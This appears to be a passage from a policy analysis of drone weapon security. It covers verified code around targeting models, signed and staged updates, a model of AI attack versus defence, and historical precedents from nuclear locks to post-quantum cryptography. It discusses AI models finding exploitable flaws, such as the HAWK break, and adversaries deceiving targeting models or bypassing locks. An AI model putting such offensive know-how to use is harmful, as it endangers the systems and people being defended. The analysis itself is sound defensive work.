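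In the meantime, engineers can put formally verified code around an unverified target-recognition model. The model proposes a target, and a small verified program in a separate partition determines whether the drone may attack it. This program can check conditions with exact definitions, such as whether the target is inside the permitted area, whether the permitted time has run out and whether a valid order to stop has arrived. An enemy who fools the model can still make the drone miss a tank or hit a tractor inside the permitted area, but cannot make it attack outside that area. This protection depends on accurate location data, and verifying the software does not prevent an enemy from forging satellite signals.

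### What only use reveals

Some weaknesses appear only after a weapon leaves the factory. An enemy may invent a new kind of jammer or cover its trucks with a material that was in none of the training pictures. Parts that work correctly on their own can also fail when combined. Anjana Rajan, a keynote speaker at the seL4 Summit, says that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". To fix such weaknesses, a military has to be able to change the weapon after fielding it, and it can build a safe way to do so in advance.

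A signed update is the basic tool. The drone carries only a public key, which can check the manufacturer's signatures but not produce them, so an enemy who takes apart a captured drone finds nothing that could be used to sign false updates for the others. The drone should also reject updates older than the one it has, because an enemy could otherwise send it a genuine old version with a known flaw.

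The attack on Quantum Systems points to a weakness in this scheme, since an intruder inside the company may be able to get a false file signed. If the drone accepted only updates signed by both the manufacturer and the army's own test unit, the intruder would have to break into both organisations or get the false file past the testers. However, the army would then have to test every update before signing it, including urgent ones.

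Staged release limits the damage when a bad update gets through. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones and sends each update to 100 of them first. If the update makes 3 percent of drones crash, the chance of at least one crash among the first 100 is about 95 percent, and the army can then stop the release. If the update crashes only one drone in 1,000, that chance falls to about 10 percent. And if an attacker has written the update to do nothing until a certain date, the first 100 drones will show no sign of it before then.

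The army could also stage the release, leaving part of its fleet on the previous version for some weeks so that a flaw in the new version cannot ground every drone. This protects well against the army's own mistakes but less well against a patient enemy, because the drones still on the previous version keep whatever flaw the update was meant to fix. Once the enemy captures one drone with the update and one without, it can compare the two and find that flaw.

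### Whether security has to cost time

Much of the delay that people blame on security comes from waiting and repetition. If a review lasts six months but testers work on the weapon for only three weeks, the military could save about five months without removing any tests.

Real timetables leave time to build defences before fielding. DARPA says developmental and cyber testing can last 12 to 18 months in a typical software upgrade for an older weapon. The HACMS team replaced most of the quadcopter's software and handed it to the attackers after 16 months, and flew the modified helicopter 18 months earlier than planned. DARPA wants to use proofs to move some of the checking into development, where engineers can fix a mistake on the day they make it. It also hopes the proofs can serve as evidence for an authorization to operate. These are still aims, but if the Reaper trial shows they can be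 met, better security would shorten the time to fielding.

The Pentagon tried an administrative remedy in autumn 2026, in a memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Its press release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, sets out the main changes:

- **Authorization to operate:** one process for the whole department should cut approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks.
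- **Weapons safety:** a service may not repeat a review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- **Legal review:** lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- **Deadlines:** if an official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the defence secretary's office.

Officials should use earlier approvals and test data to speed up similar decisions. They may grant temporary or conditional approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

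Most of this is sensible. A second review of an identical weapon for an identical purpose rarely finds anything new, and a temporary approval is a kind of staged release. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "comparable". A jammer approved for a desert base may behave differently beside a civilian airport, and a learned detector can lose accuracy when the background changes. Reuse also spreads mistakes, because if the first testers missed a flaw, every unit that relies on their approval fields the weapon with that flaw and without another review.

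The memorandum also favours approval over refusal. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, in a version dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the Pentagon's work against drones. Neither Vincent nor the press release mentions a similar record of approvals that turn out badly, so an official who wants to avoid a bad record will approve doubtful cases. That bias may be right for a base that drones fly over every night, since these weapons are mostly defensive and delay clearly leaves the base exposed. It would be a worse rule for strike drones, which the memorandum does not cover.

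The Pentagon's September rules for AI-written code strike a better balance. They encourage developers to use AI but hold them fully accountable for what it writes, and require the same kinds of review and security testing as for human-written code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, adds that teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If a model later turns out to be prone to a particular flaw, the Pentagon can look up which weapons contain its code. Developers may not paste non-public code into unapproved AI tools, which keeps the code away from outsiders who might search it for weaknesses.

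The human review that the rules require for sensitive changes may become a bottleneck, because an AI model can write them much faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers who fall behind will either delay the release or start to skim. Machine-checked proofs could reduce their work, because a reviewer who trusts the checker can concentrate on whether the requirement is right. The instruction's preference for reusing code also helps. MeriTalk reports that departments must share custom-built code through common repositories, so one careful review can serve many programmes. As with the counter-drone memorandum, the danger is that those programmes could also share a mistake.

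### Does AI help the attacker more?

Defenders can use AI to find flaws in a weapon's code before fielding it, and attackers can use the same tools afterwards. Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a family of open-source programming languages, told the seL4 Summit that AI code analysis had gone from being an annoyance in early 2025 to uncovering critical vulnerabilities by early 2026.

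*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models who gains more when a defender and an attacker each invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens its attacks and also weakens defences the other side has already built, for example by finding ways past a detector. Bono calls the loss from this second effect the adversarial discount.

The model compares what one more unit of investment would achieve on each side. The ratio R divides the attacker's gain by the defender's. If R is below 1, an extra unit of defence reduces the chance of a break-in by more than an extra unit of attack raises it. Before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is

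R = αN^ρ / (δs[1 + γ(N − 1)]).

Here α is the strength of the attacker's AI, δ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, and s is how much information the defender's AI has. N is the number of places to attack. The exponent ρ, from 0 to 1, measures how much the defender's attention weakens when it is spread over many places. γ, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a warning in one place helps to detect attacks in the others.

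Suppose α is 1, δs is 2 and ρ is 1, so that ten places get a tenth of the attention each. With a single place to defend, R is 0.5 and the defender has the advantage. A drone force might have ten, including radio links, update servers, planning software and suppliers. The ratio then depends on how well warnings travel:

| Sharing of warnings (γ) | R with ten places to attack | Who gains more from one extra unit |
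|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | Attacker |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | Attacker |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | Defender, slightly |
| 1 | 0.5 | Defender |

In this example the balance tips at a γ of about 0.44. The Pentagon would have had a low γ in 2018, when officials who studied flaws across many weapons could not tell other programmes about them. The warning group that Ukrainian authorities and drone makers have agreed to set up should raise γ. Bono expects organisations to share too little in this way, because each bears the burden of its own contribution while everyone benefits.

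The adversarial discount enters once the defender has invested. With one place to attack, an attacker who has not yet started using AI, and a defender who has invested an amount d, the ratio becomes

R = α(1 + δsd)/(δs) + βd,

where β is the rate at which the attacker's AI wears down defences. With β at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, R rises from 0.5 when d is 0 to 1 when d is one third, and to 2 when d is 1. The more the defender has built, the more the attacker gains by learning to get around it.

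Defence can still help when R is high. If the chance of a break-in was 20 percent at the start, a defender who invests 1 while the attacker invests nothing cuts it to about 8 percent, even though R has quadrupled. The ratio measures the value of the next unit of investment, and a defender who sees a high ratio should expect the attacker to invest.

The model fits a company's network better than a drone, because a drone flying with its radio off can't warn other drones that something is fooling its camera. Bono also notes that sharing signals cannot stop the initial break-in at a supplier, only what the intruder does next, so it would have helped Quantum Systems' customers more than Quantum itself. Proofs also differ from the defences in the model, because an attacker with better AI can search for a false assumption behind a proof but cannot make a correct proof wrong. This is a reason to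 prioritise proofs, where they are possible, over detectors that an enemy can learn to evade.

### The shrinking interval before an attack

Bono expects attackers to keep one advantage even if both sides have the same AI. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, while defenders have to fix it without breaking a system that people depend on. This advantage matters more now that attacks come sooner. According to the Zero Day Clock, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026.

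By these figures, a military upgrade that takes 12 to 18 months to test would have arrived, on average, between the day of the first attack and six months after it in 2021. In 2026, the weapon would be exposed for nearly the whole 12 to 18 months. This comparison exaggerates the danger for a drone that seldom connects to anything, because the enemy also has to reach it. The average also doesn't reflect the many flaws that attackers leave alone. But no plausible speeding up of patches would make up for so large a change, since even a programme that cut its testing from 12 months to one would still be about a month late.

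Faster repair is therefore useful but no longer enough by itself. It is more promising to build systems with fewer flaws and to isolate those that remain, so that an attacker who exploits one compromises only one component, such as the camera.

### Project Glasswing

Another way to deal with the shrinking interval is to let defenders use a new tool before attackers can. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

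The exclusive period lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards presumably extended the head start somewhat, but only against people who had to use Anthropic's version.

It is uncertain how much the defenders gained. A June 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws. Being able to exploit flaws helps them see which are urgent, but it helps attackers more, so keeping the model from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to defenders.

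Two months of early access to a model is useful to a company that updates its software every week, but it is very little time for a weapon. Even if a Pentagon programme had received a complete list of its flaws and the repairs for them on the first day, a 12-month test would have ended about ten months after the model's public release. A military can benefit from early access only if it can already test and send out updates quickly, which depends on preparation before fielding.

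Glasswing also depended on the company with the dangerous model wanting the defenders to win, and a rival state wants the opposite. If its laboratories build a model that is unusually good at breaking into drones, it will not announce the model or give the Pentagon early access. It will search captured drones for common flaws and keep what it finds secret for use in a war. American developers can give their own government early access, and the June memorandum requires agencies to get the most advanced models without delay. That gives defenders a head start over attackers who rely on American models, but not over a state that has good models of its own.

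## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Governments have often had to choose whether to field a technology before securing it. Four cases are well documented: nuclear weapons, missiles with several warheads, computer networks, and encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Useful questions about each are whether anyone knew of the danger before fielding, who could have delayed it, what finally led to safeguards, and how long that took. All four have civilian counterparts. Power stations also use nuclear fission, for example, and a rocket stage that aims several warheads works much like one that puts several satellites into different orbits.

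### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever its leader orders their use, and never at any other time. These aims conflict because a lock that stops a thief will also stop a bomber crew whose code has not arrived. If every lock opens only with a code from one headquarters, an enemy can disable every bomb at once by destroying the headquarters before anyone sends the code.

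For most of the 1950s the United States gave priority to readiness. From 1954 it kept nuclear weapons in Europe, many of them intended for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles. American guards and custodians were the main protection against misuse. Officials in the Kennedy administration feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements were legal.

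After reading a report from Congress's atomic energy committee, Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans to lock them. On 6 June 1962 he signed the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon already with NATO commands or on its way to them, including those for American forces. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

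A permissive action link (PAL) is what Bellovin (2004) describes as a cryptographic combination lock. An early version, on the Pershing missile, was an electromechanical switch that kept the crew from arming the warhead until someone entered a four-digit code. The soldiers at the base would receive the code only with permission to fire. Some bombs had a similar switch that the crew operated from a controller in the cockpit.

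Four digits give 10,000 possible codes. A thief trying one every 30 seconds would need about 83 hours to try them all, and would find the right one after about 42 hours on average, so the early locks mainly gave troops time to recover the weapon. Later locks used longer codes and shut themselves down after a few wrong guesses. With six digits and ten guesses, the thief's chance is one in 100,000. A thief could also try to wire around the switch. Bellovin quotes one designer who wanted bypassing a PAL to be "as complex as performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Designers therefore put the switch where it is very hard to reach.

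The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, resisted the locks. They argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their job. They were right about any one weapon, since a lock adds one more thing that can fail. But they overlooked the effect on the force as a whole. Kennedy would not send more weapons without locks, so the locks allowed units to get weapons sooner. Engineers also chose the word "permissive" in "permissive action link" to soothe the generals. The first name was "prescribed action link", or "prohibited action link" in Bellovin's version.

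Fitting the locks took a long time, even though it had the highest priority. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that several kinds of short-range nuclear weapon still lacked them, and the Pentagon took two more years to fit them. In 1981 about half of all American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks, and the last of these stayed in use until 1987.

A lock is also useless if its owners bypass it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force answered that nobody had ever used that code to enable a missile. Both statements can be true, because nobody has ever launched a Minuteman in a war. Officers who expect a lock to make them lose a battle will look for a way around it, and if a drone's limits are a line in a settings file, they can easily change it.

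Permissive action links (PALs), the code locks on nuclear weapons, are the best precedent for a hardware lock that keeps a drone's warhead from arming without a signed approval. The precedent is limited, though, because an unlocked bomb goes where its crew aimed it, while an autonomous drone still has to choose a target, and an enemy can deceive it as it does. The bomb's code had to arrive only once, before the attack, whereas a drone may need its approval in mid-flight over a jammed radio. Presidents took a personal interest in PALs because losing a single nuclear weapon could be a catastrophe, and they are unlikely to pay the same attention to the loss of a $500 drone.

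### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. To see why this is dangerous, suppose two rivals each keep 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it hits.

| Warheads per missile | Warheads sent to each silo | Missiles fired | Attacker has left | Victim has left |
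|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 | 334 | 666 | 200 |
| 3 | 2 | 667 | 333 | 40 |

The side that strikes first disarms itself if its missiles carry one warhead each, but comes out far ahead if they carry three, so in a crisis each side has a reason to shoot before the other does. This is Schneider's capability/vulnerability paradox applied to missile silos instead of networks. The table leaves out submarines and bombers, many of which would survive to retaliate, so a first strike would still have been nearly suicidal.

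American analysts had identified the problem with multiple-warhead missiles by 1963. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs held eight days of hearings on it in the summer of 1969 and published its findings that October in *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). There was still time to stop, since the United States had flight-tested the system in 1968 but did not begin fielding the three-warhead Minuteman III until 1970, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, and the Soviet Union had not yet begun testing its own.

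People who wanted a delay focused on flight tests, because no military would rely on a missile system it had never flown and each side could watch the other's tests from a distance. An official advisory committee under John McCloy told the Nixon administration that the United States could monitor a ban on further tests without sending inspectors, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016). Some officials also warned that testing just before the first strategic arms talks might push Moscow into a propaganda fight when it seemed to be taking the talks seriously.

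Supporters of MIRVs pointed out that the Soviet Union was building missile defences, which many warheads arriving at once could overwhelm. They thought that even if a treaty limited such defences, MIRVs would be insurance in case Moscow broke it. They also doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Krepon explains in *Why MIRV?* that the Soviets had flown their heaviest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads, and American officials could not be certain that these were unguided. The warheads were in fact unguided, but opponents of a ban argued that the Soviets had already done what it was meant to prevent.

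The 2016 post plays down verification and concludes that the Nixon administration mainly wanted to keep its freedom of action. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in 1983 that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban, while Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, wrote that the Americans made little effort because they had MIRVs ready and the Soviets did not. Arms Control Wonk (2009) prefers Dobrynin's account. It seems more plausible, although an ambassador's memoirs are not a neutral source.

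The American lead lasted about five years. The Soviet Union fielded its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s and was far ahead by the early 1980s, partly because its larger missiles could lift heavier warheads. According to the Department of Defense's official history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

On land, then, the first mover ended up less safe than before. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a historical paper for the Wilson Center, calls the decision self-defeating and blames Nixon and Kissinger for misjudging how fast the Soviets would catch up. Nobody can know whether Soviet engineers would have held back if the Americans had. Two Russian specialists, Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, argue that the American programme pressed Moscow into starting its own, and a review in South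 Asian Voices finds this convincing. Arbatov and Dvorkin also blame the competition for nearly 20 wasted years between the first strategic arms agreement in 1972 and the START treaty in 1991. The United States finally cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each in 2014.

In the drone game's terms, Washington overestimated V because it expected to be the only one with MIRVs for longer than it was. The same mistake is easy to make with drones, where a lead may last only months. But the MIRV case is a poor guide to what a pause in drones could achieve, because long-range missile tests are visible from far away, while a company can test targeting software indoors without being seen. The danger was also different, because MIRVs threatened the peace by working as designed, and security research could not have removed that threat.

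### The Ware report and computer networks

In October 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, now DARPA, set up a task force on how to protect classified information in computers that many people used at once. Willis Ware of RAND led it, and its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is still called the Ware report.

On a shared computer, different users' programs run side by side, so a single defect in the operating system can expose every file. The task force concluded that engineers could secure a closed system, in which every user had a security clearance and guards protected every terminal and line, but not an open one, which uncleared people could reach over ordinary lines, as they now reach the internet.

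A Defense Science Board task force on computer security conceded that its report contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library did not. The Pentagon classified it anyway, because readers would take it for official policy, and the findings did not reach the public until October 1979. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) later credited the report with starting the field of computer security in the Defense Department, but the secrecy kept it from civilian engineers who were designing networks in the 1970s.

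Ware gave a similar warning in public the same year as the secret report. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) urged people to work out safeguards before data banks spread without control. He did not expect the operators to do this unprompted, because they were in business for profit, might neither know nor care what their customers did with the data, and had no trade body to police them. He thought the government might have to intervene.

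The agency that had commissioned the report linked the first computers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in late 1969, a few months before the task force finished. The early users were mostly researchers who trusted each other. Each new computer made the network more useful, since ten computers can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950. Whoever connected got this benefit at once, while the harm from poor security came years later and fell mostly on other people. The agency could have held the network back in 1970 if it had been willing to give up research it wanted, but nobody could have done so by the mid-1980s.

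An attack changed people's minds in November 1988, nearly 19 years after the Ware report. A student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, crippled several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Within weeks DARPA was paying for the first emergency response team.

Adding security afterwards has been slow because nobody can change every computer at once. Many applications and devices carry their own encryption code, so an organisation has to find and update each copy, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* points out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) surveys ways to make such changes easier in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025). Replacing one old cipher, Triple DES, with its successor took 23 years, according to a figure quoted from that paper by Qryptonic (2025), a security company that sells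 help with these replacements.

The Pentagon had Ware's warning before anyone else, but it still fielded weapons before securing them, as had happened with the internet. Its Predator drones sent video unencrypted, and almost half a century after Ware's report, its testers were still using default passwords to break into new weapons.

Drones should be easier to secure than the internet was, because the defence ministry that owns them can refuse to pay for insecure ones, a power nobody had over the internet. But the ministry has less room for error. Engineers could fix the internet over decades while it was in use, and people lost only time or money in most attacks, whereas an army may not discover a flaw in its drones until a war has started.

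### Encryption ready before the machine that breaks it

Much of today's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA, the oldest practical system of this kind, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but no ordinary computer can recover them from the product in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which calculates using the physics of very small particles, could find the primes quickly. No quantum computer is anywhere near large enough yet. The largest number one has factored without cheating is 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025).

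With quantum computing, work on the defence began before the attack was possible. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told its partners to prepare for algorithms that resist quantum computers (Bellovin, *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition the next year. It picked four designs in 2022 and published three finished standards in August 2024, about eight years after the competition began (FedScoop, *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*).

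The two main standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The third, SLH-DSA, is a backup signature standard that uses different mathematics in case ML-DSA fails. NIST has since chosen HQC as a backup for ML-KEM too (*HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*).

Governments had a reason to hurry even before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break their encryption, because an enemy could record encrypted messages and read them once the machine existed. Suppose a secret has to last 20 years, the switch to new encryption takes 10, and the machine arrives in 15. A message sent in year 10, just before the switch is complete, should stay secret until year 30, but the enemy can read it in year 15, so even a switch that starts today is too late. Bellovin writes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or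 more.

Tactical drones need much less of this protection, because the enemy gains little by reading last year's flight orders. A drone's digital signatures matter for longer, because a forged software update can do harm as long as the drone is in service.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, holds up the post-quantum encryption standards as an example of planning for things that do not exist yet. Adopting them is taking longer. By October 2025, most human traffic through Cloudflare, a large internet company, had post-quantum encryption. The US government is slower. According to MeriTalk, agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest.

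### HAWK, which failed before anyone used it

In 2022 NIST also asked for more signature schemes. One candidate, HAWK, appealed to engineers partly because its keys were small. After two rounds of expert review over two years, it was among nine schemes that reached the third round on 14 May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). NIST's one reservation was that it wanted a fuller understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions". Cryptographers discussed that phrase in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on NIST's public forum.

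Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, then found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attacker who found a certain symmetry in the grid could break in faster, but nobody knew whether such a symmetry could be found in HAWK's grid. One copy of the model gave up on the idea as infeasible, and a second made it work. The person supervising them was not an expert on lattices.

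The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as big to give the promised protection, and small keys were a main reason to use HAWK. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

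Nobody had to recall or repair anything. If an army had already built HAWK into the chips that check its drones' updates, it would have had to replace the chips or accept weaker protection across the fleet.

NIST runs its competitions to get this kind of result. In December 2025, one of its staff had publicly encouraged people to attack the candidates (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). Others also found faults in HAWK. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, showed that it lacked some additional protections that its specification claimed, because its signature verifier barely checks the keys it receives. Researchers had already broken an earlier candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

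The episode also reduces confidence in schemes that pass expert review, because experts studied HAWK for two years and missed a weakness that a model found in under three days. If HAWK had entered the competition five years earlier, it might have become a standard before any AI was good enough to find the flaw. Human checking is also becoming the slow step. The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to confirm that the attack was correct.

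### The alarms of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An independent panel of 21 cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new method overtakes older ones only on lattices far larger than anyone uses.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the old method takes 2^(n/2) steps on a lattice of size n, and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old method needs 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one needs 2¹²⁸⁰. But the new method's step count grows more slowly, so it needs fewer steps once n passes about 6,400. For the real attack, the panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

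The panel expected the attack to improve but still recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also wanted engineers to design systems that let them replace an algorithm quickly, and NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics. Standardising more schemes follows the same logic as buying two drone designs whose flaws are unrelated.

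NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to switch faster, starting with critical systems. NIST also plans to retire the old algorithms sooner than intended but has not given new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed a separate, more pressing discovery. Their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. The companies had told the US government, and on 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up the switch to those standards immediately. Neither company has published its methods.

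Outsiders have tried to infer which algorithms are weak from the ones the NSA still accepts. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the common 256-bit elliptic curves, a more compact alternative to RSA, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bellovin also thinks that some curves are weak and that RSA with long keys is still acceptable. The NSA urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. If Valsorda and Bellovin are right, organisations that promptly did so may now be worse off than those that ignored the advice.

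Cryptographers built the new standards to resist quantum computers, but the first urgent reason to adopt them seems to be mathematics that AI discovered. According to a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced within a day of the NSA's warning that they would move away from one of the doubtful curves. If NIST had waited for a working quantum computer before starting work on the standards, the world would now have only stopgaps such as longer RSA keys.

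Weapons will be among the hardest systems to move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA's advice covers weapons equipment and particularly emphasizes firmware (the software built into a device), because the hardware that checks firmware signatures may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Buyers who leave out the new protection may have to replace the hardware at great expense, the agency warned in a statement reported in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A deadline under the agency's rules for new equipment falls on 1 January 2027, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

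An enemy who learned to forge signatures on a doubtful curve could therefore sign updates for every drone whose chip relies on that curve. The algorithms in the Pentagon's small drones are not public, so it is unclear how many use such a curve. The flaw hardly matters in a drone that soldiers will fly into a target next week, but it could matter a great deal in one stored for ten years.

### Why encryption went differently

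| | Did people know beforehand? | Who could have delayed fielding? | What brought safeguards? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in Europe | In general terms | The president, who did so briefly | A presidential order | 8 years to the order, about 22 to lock all short-range weapons |
| MIRVs | Yes, and Congress held hearings | Nixon, before 1970 | Treaties | 21 years to START |
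| Computer networks | Yes, though the first links came before the report | The Pentagon's research agency at first, later nobody | Attacks | Nearly 19 years to the first response team, and still unfinished |
| Post-quantum encryption | Yes, from 1994 | Nobody needed to | A public competition | Standards came before the machine, but the switch will run to 2035 |

People recognised the danger early in all four cases, so ignorance does not explain why three of them went badly.

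Cryptographers could see the threat from quantum computers coming. Experts disagree about when a large one will arrive, but they agree that it would break widely used public-key encryption, and laboratories publish much of their progress. Drone developers have to fix a flaw before an enemy uses it, and the enemy conceals how close it is to doing so. Even a visible threat may not be enough to prevent a rush, however. American officials went ahead with MIRVs when they could have held back until they saw the first Soviet tests.

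Cryptographers could invite anyone to attack their designs, because only the keys have to stay secret. The Pentagon classified the Ware report and most details of permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, which left far fewer people able to look for mistakes. The same openness would suit a drone's update signatures or its operating system kernel, but not its targeting model, because an enemy could practise fooling it.

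The incentives also differed. A ministry that puts off new encryption saves money and trouble but gains no advantage over its enemy. In the other cases, skipping the safeguard meant having weapons that were ready to fire, a lead over Moscow, or a more useful network. Drones are closer to those cases, since an army that skips security work gets them sooner.

Encryption had all three advantages, so we cannot tell from four cases which mattered most. The nuclear locks suggest that a safeguard can start without any of these advantages if one person has enough authority. Kennedy ordered the locks 17 months after taking office, over the generals' objections. A defence secretary could do the same for drones by refusing to buy any that accept unsigned updates. But carrying out Kennedy's order took 14 years for short-range weapons alone, and a drone bought in six-month rounds would be obsolete long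 before then.

### Choosing cases to suit the argument

A writer can find support for either fielding first or securing first by choosing which earlier technologies to cite. Suppose there are 20 comparable technologies, ten supporting each side. Four chosen at random would all support securing first only about 4 percent of the time, but a writer who wants four such examples has 210 sets to choose from.

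Supporters of fielding first could cite Britain's air defence radar, which was crude when the Royal Air Force began using it in the late 1930s but helped win the Battle of Britain in 1940. Opponents could cite the V-22 Osprey programme, which skipped some tests.

Even the four cases here allow more than one reading. American nuclear weapons stood in Europe for about two decades before all the short-range ones had coded locks, and nobody set one off without permission. This could mean that guards were good enough and that waiting for the locks would have left Europe exposed, or it could mean that everyone was lucky. The record cannot settle which is right, because even if the chance of an unauthorised explosion had been 2 percent a year, the chance of 20 years without one would have been about two in three. If the internet's builders had waited until they could secure an open network, they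 would still be waiting, and it is hard to believe that the world would be better off.

Some cases are also better remembered than others. Historians write about Ware's warning because it came true. Warnings that did not come true leave less of a record, as do useful weapons that officials delayed for no good reason. A fairer test would use a fixed rule to list every major military technology since 1945, before anyone looked at how each turned out, and apply the same questions to all of them.

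Without such a list, these cases help more in deciding what to check in a particular weapon than in predicting how the competition in drones will end. For example, a buyer can find out before signing a contract whether a drone's signature chip will accept a new algorithm, without resolving disputes about the Cold War.
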